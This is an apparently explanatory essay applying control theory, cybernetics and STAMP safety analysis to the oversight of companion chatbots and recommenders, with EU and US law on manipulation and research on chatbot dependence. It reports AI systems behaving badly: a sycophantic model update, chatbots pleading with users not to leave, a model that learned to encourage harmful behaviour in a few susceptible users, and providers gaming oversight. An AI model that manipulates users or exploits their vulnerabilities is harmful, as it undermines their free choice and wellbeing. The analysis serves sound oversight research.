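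Engineers remove the lasting error with integral action, which makes the controller respond to accumulated error as well as current error. In the illustration, suppose S is the running total of all excesses so far, and the regulator removes a further h·S pleas each period. The loop can then settle only when S stops changing, which happens only when x equals r. With the same numbers as before, no delay, h = 0.05, and the count starting when x is at 15, x reaches 10 after about ten periods, then dips to about 9.1 before settling at exactly 10. The current excess is then zero, but S is 20, so the regulator still removes 0.05 × 20 = 1 plea per period, which cancels the growth.

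The closest legal equivalent would be a penalty that keeps increasing while a breach lasts and keeps some pressure on the provider after it complies. A fine based only on the size of the current breach would not remove the lasting excess.

Åström and Murray give a short proof that integral action, which responds to accumulated error, removes lasting error even when the process is not linear, provided the system settles. That condition matters because strong integral action can itself cause oscillation. According to *PI control*, integral action alone replaces the lasting error with a slow, oscillating response, and the usual remedy is to combine it with a response to the current error.

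Neither method helps if the regulator's powers are too limited. Suppose it can legally remove at most 2 pleas per period. Once x is above 20, growth of 10% adds more than 2 per period, so x keeps growing however high the gain is.

The illustration's least realistic feature is that it also treats g and k as fixed. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that companies learn and reorganise in response to AI regulation, that small rule changes can have disproportionate effects, and that large ones may achieve surprisingly little. A regulator therefore cannot use the numbers above to decide how large a fine should be. The qualitative lessons are more durable. Delay reduces how strong a response can safely be, and a response that fades as the breach shrinks may never end it.

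### Approval before release as feedforward control

Feedback control acts only after an error occurs. Feedforward control acts on a forecast of the disturbance, as when a driver presses the accelerator at the foot of a hill before the car slows down. For AI products, the equivalent is approval before release. Someone tests each new version and blocks or changes it if the tests predict harm. This keeps the harm from growing while people exchange evidence and legal arguments.

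This approach depends on an accurate forecast. In the illustration with g = 0.1, k = 0.3 and r = 10, a regulator that correctly predicts the growth can remove 1 extra plea in every period, and x settles at 10. If it predicts growth of only 5%, it removes 0.5 and x settles at 12.5. More generally, Åström and Murray point out that eliminating the error by feedforward requires exact knowledge of the process, which engineers usually lack, so they prefer to use integral action for that purpose.

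Feedforward control failed in this way with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's standard evaluations did not test for sycophancy, so a regulator using the same tests would also have approved the model.

Approval also has to keep up with changes to the product. A regulator that approved only the first of the 15 models behind Meta's chatbot characters would have missed whatever the later ones learned from users. Taking four months to review every version would have delayed improvements as well as faults. A sensible compromise would be to test before release for harms that people already know how to measure, and to use feedback for the rest.

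### When a recommender over-rewards engagement

Control theorists have applied these ideas in more detail to recommenders, the programs that choose posts or products for each user. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives a simple example of a reinforcing loop. A user's opinion lies between 0 and 1 and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each recommendation. To maximise engagement, the recommender shows content at 1 to everyone whose opinion is above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. If opinions move a tenth of the way each time, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten recommendations.

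The remedy in this example is to show some content at random. In a simulation of 100 users, more random content made opinions less extreme but also reduced engagement. In the earlier illustration's terms, this lowers g, the growth of the harm, without needing a faster or stronger regulator. De Pasquale and colleagues admit that their picture of engagement is too simple, since people also engage with content that enrages them.

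How heavily can a platform reward engagement before the loop becomes unstable? Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, derive a condition. In their model, opinions settle by themselves if there is no recommender. The recommender then chooses a stance u for each user on each topic so as to minimise a total cost over time. For one user and one topic, with x as the distance of the user's opinion from where it would otherwise settle (here the neutral point), the cost at each moment is

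(P + D)·x² − E·x·u + X·u²

P is the penalty for extreme opinions, D the penalty for moving people away from the opinions they would otherwise hold, and X the penalty for strong or frequent recommendations. E is the reward for recommendations that agree with the user, which stands in for engagement. For a given x, the cheapest choice is u = E·x/(2X), which brings the cost down to

[P + D − E²/(4X)]·x²

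If the bracket is positive, extreme opinions are costly and the optimal recommender keeps them in check. If it is negative, the recommender scores better the more extreme the user becomes. The loop is therefore safe when

P + D > E²/(4X)

The engagement weight is squared in the condition, so a platform that doubles it must quadruple P + D if X stays the same. With many users and topics, Mariano and Frasca compare the largest engagement weight with the smallest penalties, so the condition is sufficient but sometimes stricter than necessary.

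An extended version, Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, adds a penalty for recommendations far from the user's current view, and lists five failures that can occur when the weights leave the safe region:

1. An optimal policy exists, but under it some opinions still grow without limit.
2. The platform can get ever closer to the best possible score, but no policy reaches it.
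3. The cost ignores some combination of opinions, so the optimal policy lets it run away.
4. The recommender can adjust correctly for people's underlying beliefs, but the instability remains.
5. No constant adjustment for those beliefs exists, so the design method produces no policy of the intended form.

A loop that breaks the condition is no longer guaranteed to be stable, but it is not always unstable. Mariano and Frasca recommend that platforms treat the conditions as "design guardrails" when setting their weights. In a later paper, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), they design recommenders that stay inside the safe region, including some that use only partial information about the network.

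The condition appeals to an overseer because it concerns the company's objective, which someone could inspect before any harm appears. But real platforms may have no single formula for their objective, and the proofs rest on strong assumptions. In the proofs, the recommender knows every user's opinion on every topic and the fixed network of who influences whom. Engagement consists only of agreement, the penalties are quadratic, and the recommender can push any stance, however extreme. The failures in the conference paper come from constructed examples with one user and two topics.

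*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the recommender can see opinions. Its system observes only clicks, uses them to estimate both opinions and the effect of its own recommendations, and balances engagement against polarisation. In simulations, the system greatly reduced polarisation while keeping engagement high. The stability guarantee still assumes that opinions settle quickly when recommendations stay constant, and the design treats them as settled before the recommender acts again.

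These results come from theory or simulations, not measurements of platforms. They also concern opinions, so the proofs do not automatically apply to sycophancy or emotional dependence. They do show that an objective that penalizes harm can still produce an unstable loop if the reward for engagement is large enough.

### Equal impact over repeated interactions

A regulator also has to decide whose outcomes to control. Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, propose two goals from civil-rights law, equal treatment and equal impact. Equal treatment requires the system to give everyone the same information in a single pass through the loop. Equal impact requires that, over repeated interactions, each person's average outcome approach a stable value that is the same for everyone and does not depend on where they started. Both goals can also apply within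 a group of similar people, such as those with similar incomes.

Their main example is a lender that offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted. This treats applicants equally, but people on low incomes will default more often, and the lender will then refuse them in later rounds. A loan of three times the applicant's salary treats people differently, but more of them can repay and build a credit history. An audit of a single round of decisions would miss this difference.

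Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 households at a time, using American income figures by race from 2002 to 2020. The lender retrained its scoring rule every year on past repayments. Over five trials, the average default rates of Black, white and Asian households fell towards a similar level. The incomes came from real data, but a formula generated the repayments, so the result shows only that equal impact is possible in the model.

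The supporting theory assumes that users respond to the system probabilistically and influence one another only through what the system broadcasts. It also requires that the combined system can move from any state to any other and does not fall into a fixed cycle. Without such conditions, the long-run averages may depend on users' starting points.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that integral action, which removes lasting error, can eliminate this independence from starting points. A regulator could hold the population's average exactly at the limit while some individuals were permanently worse off because of where they started. This matters for chatbots that treat users differently. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in only 2% of users, which would barely change an average.

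Equal impact alone would not protect people from engagement pressures, because a chatbot that made all its users equally dependent would satisfy it. A regulator would need to limit the amount of harm as well as the differences in impact between people.

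## What an overseer needs: variety, a model and a chain of control

A regulator that responds promptly and in proportion can still fail if it has no power that fits the case, misunderstands the product, or issues orders that never reach the engineers who could carry them out. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations, deals with all three problems.

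### The law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1956) described regulation as a game. A source of disturbance moves first, the regulator sees the move and responds, and a table gives the outcome of each pair of moves. Ashby's tables contain letters, but the invented table below applies his rules to a companion chatbot whose provider uses one tactic at a time to keep users from leaving. The regulator can respond with one order, and each cell gives the pressure that remains.

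| Provider's tactic | Order: retrain the model | Order: restrict notifications | Order: rewrite the deletion page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleas after a goodbye | None | Pleas | Pleas |
| Wistful notifications | Notifications | None | Notifications |
| Warnings on the deletion page | Warnings | Warnings | None |

A regulator that can issue all three orders can always reach the outcome "none". If the law covers only the model's replies and notifications, the regulator has no order to use against a provider that puts warnings on its deletion page, so two outcomes are possible. If the regulator can issue only one order, three outcomes are possible.

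The general rule follows from one feature of the table. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so two tactics can end in the same outcome only if the regulator answers them differently. With R responses, each outcome can therefore cover at most R disturbances, and D disturbances must produce at least D/R different outcomes. Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities "variety" and usually measured it in logarithms. If O is the number of outcomes, his law of requisite variety is

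log O ≥ log D − log R

A regulator with 8 possible orders against 64 tactics must therefore put up with at least 8 different outcomes, however cleverly it chooses.

This is a theorem about tables, so no experiment could overturn it. It also sets only a minimum. In another of Ashby's tables, the regulator has four moves against five disturbances, but none of the moves produces outcome c, so a regulator that needed c would always fail. Similarly, an agency with many powers will fail if none of them suits the case.

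An overseer can satisfy the law by gaining more responses or by reducing the number of states it must handle. If every app used the same deletion page, the table would lose a row. A broader order can also make several tactics count as one. If each response gives the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum falls to D/(R × k). A single order against any message that discourages leaving, through any channel, would give k = 3 in the example and could replace three separate orders.

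Ashby contrasts a fencer, who parries each thrust, with a tortoise, whose shell blunts every blow the same way. A regulator that answers each new tactic with a new order is acting like the fencer. A ban on notifications from companion apps works like the shell, but it would also block a reminder the user asked for.

Ashby showed that a regulator cannot remove more variety than it can take in as information. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions whose manoeuvres can vary by 10 million bits a day, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, but his signallers can deliver at most 576,000 bits a day. An agency with a dozen staff would be in a similar position if it tried to review a chatbot's conversations one by one.

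### What the good regulator theorem proves

The regulator in the example must also match each tactic to the right order. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) studies this requirement in a setup where the system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. The paper calls a regulator optimal if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. It proves that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule, or mapping, that assigns one action to each state of the system.

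The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator, faced with the same state, sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could lower the entropy by choosing the action that leads to the more common outcome slightly more often, so it was not optimal. Every action that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can keep one of those actions and drop the rest without changing the outcome, which leaves one action per state.

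The encyclopedia entry *good regulator theorem*, on doc.surf, records concerns that the proof does not fully support the paper's title. The proof requires only a list of states and the action to take in each, whereas most people would expect a model to represent how a system works. "If pleas, retrain; if notifications, restrict; if warnings, rewrite" would qualify. So would a rule that gave the same action for every state, if that worked best.

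Conant and Ashby also accept that a regulator can be equally successful without being a model, though they regard any such regulator as needlessly complicated. Some later versions drop this qualification, such as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, which extends the claim to any regulator that can confine a system's fluctuations. Entropy is also a poor measure of success for a regulator of chatbots, because it measures only how steady the outcomes are. Keeping every user at the same high level of dependence would give an entropy of zero.

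The theorem is still useful in practice because it shows that an overseer must be able to tell states apart when the best action depends on the state. A regulator that assumed a chatbot treats everybody alike would miss the harm in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, where it reached only 2% of users. Conant and Ashby add that the rule must change when the system's behaviour changes, so an update to a chatbot can make a regulator's understanding of it out of date.

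They also rank feedforward control, which acts on causes, above feedback. In an AI company, the cause is often a sales target or a new reward signal, and an outside audit cannot detect either one.

### How organisations manage variety, and how they drift

No chief executive can personally match the variety of a large company. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, took up this problem in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). His viable system model describes five functions that an organisation needs in order to survive in a changing world:

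1. Operations do the work.
2. Coordination stops the operating units from getting in one another's way.
3. Control allocates resources and checks on current performance.
4. Intelligence studies the outside world and the future.
5. Policy settles conflicts between present performance and future needs.

Each operating unit contains the same five functions on a smaller scale. It deals with most problems itself and passes only those it cannot handle to the level above. Under Beer's model, the weakness behind OpenAI's sycophantic update may have been a missing connection between intelligence and control, since the company's research on emotional reliance played no part in the launch decision.

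Even a well-organised company can cross a safety limit without anyone deciding to do so. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, staff have an unacceptable workload beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures push towards the safety boundary. People vary how they work from day to day, so they keep discovering which variations are cheaper or easier.

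Crossing a safety limit often has no visible effect at first, because hazardous industries install several layers of defence and the others still hold when one lapses. Rasmussen traces the 1987 capsizing of a British ferry off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge to earlier choices about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Different people had made these choices at different times, mostly to save money or time, and none of them could see how the choices combined.

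A chatbot provider that tries many small changes and keeps those that raise engagement is exploring the same kind of space Rasmussen described, although he did not write about chatbots. A/B tests search that space far more systematically than a dock worker taking shortcuts. The safety boundary is also harder to see, because emotional dependence produces nothing as obvious as a capsized ferry.

Much of Rasmussen's evidence comes from accident investigations, where drift is easy to find in hindsight. Investigators rarely study companies that faced the same pressures without an accident. His account therefore explains how drift happens better than it predicts which companies will drift too far.

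Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins last, since people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns help only as long as they continue. He prefers to show people where the boundary is and let them learn to work near it. For a companion chatbot, a provider could display the rate of pleas and its legal limit beside the engagement figures the product team already watches.

### STAMP: accidents as failures of control

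Rasmussen drew risk management as a ladder from government down to the hazardous process, with laws and plans going down and reports coming up. The American engineer Nancy Leveson developed this approach into STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a chemical reactor. Each controller, whether a person or a program, chooses commands using a process model, which is its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. Feedback from below updates this picture.

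An accident occurs when the controls fail to enforce a constraint. This can happen even if no part breaks, since software can cause a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended. Leveson also examines the conditions that allowed the immediate events. At the Texas City oil refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, the control board gave operators inaccurate information. Auditors had identified serious risks, but managers did not act on them, and the culture discouraged staff from reporting problems upwards.

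The table below sketches a STAMP hierarchy for an imaginary companion chatbot. The constraint is that users must be able to leave without pressure. The regulator has set the limit used earlier, which allows the chatbot to plead with users to stay after at most 1 goodbye in 100.

| Controller | Command it sends down | Report it receives | One plausible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A law against pressuring users to stay | The regulator's annual report | The law covers the chatbot's replies but not notifications |
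| Regulator | The limit on pleas, and orders to comply | The provider's test results, and complaints from users | It relies on tests of a version that the provider has since replaced |
| Provider's executives | Business targets, and rules on who can stop a launch | Revenue figures and launch reviews | They reward growth and give safety staff no veto |
| Provider's safety staff | Conditions that each new version must meet | Test results from the product team | They test single replies and miss pressure that builds over weeks |
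| Product team | Training data, reward signals and system prompts | Ratings, A/B results and conversation records | It reads extra messages after a goodbye as enjoyment |

These failures can combine even if everyone obeys the rules. The product team removes the pleas and meets the limit. A/B tests then favour notifications that make users feel guilty for leaving, and the safety staff have no test for those. The executives and the regulator see rising use and a clean compliance record. Disciplining the product team would not fix the causes at the other levels.

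Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw the hierarchy, look for commands that could be unsafe, and work out how those commands could lead to a loss. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, wrong or late, or because it ends too soon, as when an order against pleas expires after six months.

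*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Its conditions for control are a working control loop, requisite variety and sufficient agreement between the goals of the different parts. A provider that pays its product team for messages sent and its safety staff for fewer pleas creates conflicting goals within its own hierarchy.

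Many industries now use tools based on STAMP, but Leveson acknowledges that scientific comparisons with older methods are only beginning. The case for using STAMP on chatbots rests mainly on how well it describes the problem, because it has not yet been shown to produce better results.

### Two recent applications to AI

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to Avola, a program that a Dutch city uses to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The city lists Avola in a public register of its algorithms. The study's eight participants came from the city government, civil society organisations and the office of the municipal ombudsman, who handles citizens' disputes with the city. Six of them marked what was missing on a map of the system, and the researchers merged the results.

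The researchers used the combined map to work out how one error could pass through every safeguard. A caseworker trusts a wrong recommendation and refuses someone a benefit. The applicant complains, and the complaint goes back to the same caseworker. If nobody analyses complaints together, a systematic fault looks like a series of unrelated cases. The ombudsman and outside organisations then lack the technical evidence to challenge the program.

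The register recorded that the city had assessed the program's effect on fundamental rights but gave none of the findings. The researchers obtained the assessment, which answered a question about error measures by describing errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

The scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence of rights violations. Avola also does not need to hold anyone's attention. But oversight of chatbots could easily have the same weakness. A provider could file every required report on time without including anything that would lead a regulator to act.

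In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) looked to past disasters for lessons the AI industry has yet to learn. They found organisations that underestimated risk, rewarded growth over safety, constantly rushed and discouraged people from reporting bad news. Some also assumed that a system is safe if its parts are, or passed responsibility down to operators and users.

At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, the risk department ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. In STAMP's terms, the bank received accurate feedback but adjusted its process model to fit its plans.

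Kroll and colleagues also describe a more successful practice from large technology companies. Engineers who keep online services running agree with their managers on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a service exceeds its budget, the company can delay new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can overrule this, but the process is designed to make that difficult. A provider could adopt a similar budget for pleas or signs of compulsive use.

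Kroll and colleagues recognise a limit to the comparison. Downtime costs a company money, so the company has its own reasons to keep the promise. They conclude that where safety reduces profit in both the short and long term, the commitment must come from outside, for example through regulation.

### Objections to treating oversight as control

Unlike a room controlled by a thermostat, a company may redesign its product to get round a rule. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* develops this objection, describing how a company can split up or rebrand a system to stay below a legal threshold, or move a risky function to a business that nobody monitors. Compliance then improves on paper while the harm continues elsewhere. Companies have a clear enough incentive to do this, but the paper does not measure how often it happens.

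Companies' ability to adapt is a good reason to reject fixed lists of forbidden tactics, but the cybernetic approach still applies. In Ashby's game the disturbance already moves first, and a company that invents new tactics raises the variety its regulator must match. Broad duties are one answer. Rasmussen reports that detailed American safety rules typically took six to ten years to develop, and that a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards greatly strengthened regulators' ability to protect workers. A similar duty on chatbot providers would cover tactics not yet invented, though it would leave companies less certain of what the law allows. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* recommends simulating rules before adopting them and revising them as companies respond.

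Another objection comes from second-order cybernetics, which the Austrian-born scientist Heinz von Foerster developed in the 1970s. It studies observers as part of the systems they observe. A regulator affects the company it measures, because it chooses what to count and a company that knows what is being counted will change its behaviour. The regulator's view of the product may also come largely from categories and data that the company supplies.

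Some measurements are less subjective than others. Two teams of testers can separately say goodbye to a chatbot 1,000 times and compare how many pleas to stay they receive. But the people who designed the test still chose to count pleas rather than, say, lost sleep. A map of the system should therefore include the overseer, its budget, its sources of information and whoever checks its work.

The language of control can also make political choices look technical. Calling a plea a "disturbance" implies that it is unwelcome, and a limit of 1 in 100 reflects someone's view of how much pressure is acceptable. In the Dutch study, a member of the ombudsman's staff said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. De Troya and colleagues accept that system maps cannot convey the human story, and conclude that the roles and power of the people involved affect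 what a map includes.

A careful map can at least reveal some of these choices. City staff added to the map the politicians who had commissioned both Avola and the register, and civil society staff added complaint channels missing from the register. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014), who explicitly treat control as a metaphor for managing safety, argue that using the metaphor well requires identifying the people, technology, organisation and information involved. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to someone, so one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it.

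Specifying the hierarchy does not determine its targets. An adult who enjoys a clingy fictional partner and a parent worried about a lonely 14-year-old could agree on the whole hierarchy and still want different limits.

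## Deciding what counts as harm: legal tests, scales and standards

The limit of 1 plea per 100 goodbyes in the earlier examples is invented. Real laws use phrases such as "significant harm" or "substantial injury", and a regulator has to decide whether a product fits them. Psychologists' questionnaires can help by measuring dependence, and technical standards can help by describing good practice, but neither yet provides a numerical limit that a regulator could copy into an order.

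### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The ban on harmful manipulation took effect in February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how national authorities should apply the ban, though they do not bind the courts. All four of these conditions must hold:

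1. A company places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision those people would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

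Suppose a companion app sold in Europe answers a user's goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" De Freitas and colleagues tested this line in their farewell experiment.

The app meets the first condition by being on sale, and it probably meets the second. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as those that are designed or objectively aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting a psychological weakness. The plea exploits guilt and good manners. A user who recognises the tactic may still have a case, because the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. No one at the company needs to have intended the manipulation. The guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate because reinforcement learning rewards it, and engagement metrics can cause this kind of drift. However,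 a provider that took appropriate preventive measures is not in breach if the manipulation is incidental.

The third condition is harder to meet. People who received this plea stayed for an average of 42 seconds, compared with 16 after a neutral farewell, so it changed their behaviour. But an appreciable impairment means a substantially reduced ability to decide, and these participants had a prominent button for ending the conversation. Authorities normally consider the average person in the group that the system affects, but they can consider particular individuals if the system tailors its manipulation, as a chatbot would if it had learned to exploit only its most susceptible users.

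A single plea would almost certainly fail the fourth condition. An extra 26 seconds at every daily goodbye adds up to about 2.6 hours a year, which is a nuisance but hardly a significant harm. The Commission tells authorities to weigh the harm's severity, cumulative effects, scale, and duration or reversibility, along with the vulnerability of the people affected. The case against the app would therefore have to show how months of such pleas affect someone.

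The guidelines describe two companion apps, one that the ban covers and one that it does not. The first uses emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. It illustrates the psychological harm the ban is meant to prevent. The second is human-like and makes people more engaged, but does nothing else likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. An authority needs evidence about dependence to tell them apart. It does not have to wait for the harm to happen, and the guidelines give addiction-like behaviour as a case in which harm may take time to appear.

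A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority need not prove that the system impaired an informed decision, because these people are already less able to protect themselves. According to the guidelines, a chatbot that simulates human emotion can foster unhealthy attachment in children. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this ban, since anyone can be lonely. To protect lonely adults from a companion app, an authority would have to use the general ban on manipulation.

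*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the significant-harm threshold is too high and leaves out much of the manipulation that language models are capable of. That is a fair reading, but the paper also treats the ban as limited to intentional manipulation, which the Commission's guidelines contradict. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, leaves open whether their dark patterns (designs that steer users against their own interests) meet the Article 5 test. It recommends classing services with significant potential to form relationships as "high-risk" under the Act, which would give providers duties such as risk management without anyone first having to prove harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) finds it unclear which of the Act's categories companions currently belong in. One candidate is the high-risk category for emotion recognition, but its context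 suggests that legislators were mainly thinking of systems that classify people by their faces or other biometric data.

European consumer law may be easier to use, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. A regulator must show that an unfair practice is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, continuing to use a service counts as such a decision. A plea that keeps people in an app for another half a minute could plausibly meet this test, but the regulator would still have to show that the plea was misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair.

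### Unfair and deceptive practices in American law

The United States has no close federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices that long predates chatbots.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, which helps the case against a plea that millions of users receive. But the statement also says that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that pleas damaged people's health or led them to keep paying for subscriptions they wanted to cancel.

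The provider would argue that anyone can close the app. That argument is strong for most adults but weaker for children and people who have repeatedly tried to stop. The balance of benefits favours the FTC, because enjoyment did not explain why participants in the farewell experiment stayed longer.

The FTC considers a practice deceptive if a statement, omission or other conduct is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their decisions about the product. A chatbot that says "I need you" is saying something literally false, but the company could argue that reasonable adults know a program does not need them. If the company aims a practice at children, the FTC asks how a reasonable child would understand it. Appeals to curiosity are harder to challenge as deceptive, because a chatbot that promises "one more thing" and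 then delivers it has not lied, even though this tactic kept people longest.

The deception test may work better when applied to a company's own promises. If a provider advertised a companion as designed for its users' wellbeing but chose updates by how long they kept people from leaving, investigators could compare the advertised claim with the company's internal records.

### Measuring dependence

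Most chatbot dependence scales borrow from research on other behavioural addictions. Shen and colleagues list the six components of addiction that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes increasing amounts to have the same effect, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life, and returns after attempts to cut down. Psychiatric manuals give stricter criteria for gaming. The American DSM-5 lists nine symptoms of internet gaming disorder and requires at least five within 12 months. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities, and continued play despite harm, typically for 12 months.

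Researchers have written several scales for chatbots but have not agreed on a definition of chatbot addiction. Requiring symptoms to last a year would protect people from a hasty diagnosis, but it would be awkward for a regulator because any correction that depended on the diagnosis would have to wait a year. A provider might release several new models in that time.

One large trial used questionnaires that produce a score rather than a diagnosis. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal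 or the participant's choice).

The table shows how each of the four outcomes was related to time spent with the chatbot. A positive coefficient means that people who used it for longer each day finished with a higher score, after adjusting for their initial score, age, gender and experimental condition.

| Outcome | Scale | A high score means | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Feeling lonely and isolated | 0.03 |
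| Socialising | 0 to 5 | More contact with family and friends | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | Distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it | 0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | Excessive, compulsive use with harmful consequences | 0.04 |

Heavier users did worse on all four measures, but the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. The range of use was also narrow. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Scores for dependence and problematic use were close to the bottom of their scales after the first week, so there were few severe cases to study.

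Across all conditions, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season.

The comparisons between conditions are stronger evidence. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with it, compared with 4.4 for text. Yet for a given amount of use, they were less dependent than text users and reported less problematic use, although these advantages faded with longer daily use. A regulator that relied on average session length would have picked out the engaging voice as the version to worry about. Among heavy users, those assigned non-personal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, became more dependent than those who chose their own. A rule limited to romantic or therapeutic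 conversations would not cover those non-personal conversations.

Averages can also hide the people most at risk. A parallel study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those cues. Both studies had authors from OpenAI, so the researchers had access that outsiders lack, but the company had an interest in the results.

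### What later studies add

Researchers have since filled some of the gaps in the OpenAI and MIT trial. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a comparison group without a chatbot. It assigned people either to talk to the companion app Replika or to play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers checked who was still using Replika or playing the games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games proved more habit-forming than Replika among the 183 participants. This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are habit-forming for everyone who tries them. But the participants had been told to use Replika, and people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

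*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested whether a chatbot's manner can cause attachment. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, then randomly assigned people to have repeated conversations with it at different settings. A moderate setting produced the most engagement and attachment, while the strongest put people off. Over time, emotional conversations became less appealing, but people relied on the chatbot more. Relationship-seeking models also made users more distressed at separation, even though they felt less understood.

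This complicates the choice of a limit. A rule against only the most blatant displays of affection would remove behaviour that users already dislike and leave the moderate warmth that makes them most attached. An overseer should probably also ask separately whether people enjoy a chatbot and whether they feel they need it, since one can rise while the other falls.

None of these trials lasted long enough to show what happens over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, 108 of whom had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. This agrees with the pattern among heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Again, nobody assigned people to use the chatbot, so a shrinking social life may have led to companionship as well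 as the reverse. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and statistics can only partly correct for that.

### Attachment or dependence?

There is a good case for not treating attachment itself as a harm. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness, largely because people felt heard. Attachment theory, a psychological account of close relationships, holds that people become attached to a partner they find safe and reliable. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) explains that chatbots can seem safe and reliable because they are available at any hour, cost little or nothing, and do not appear annoyed or judgemental. A housebound widower who looks forward to an evening chat and would be upset to lose it is attached, and he might score high on distress at separation without having given up anything.

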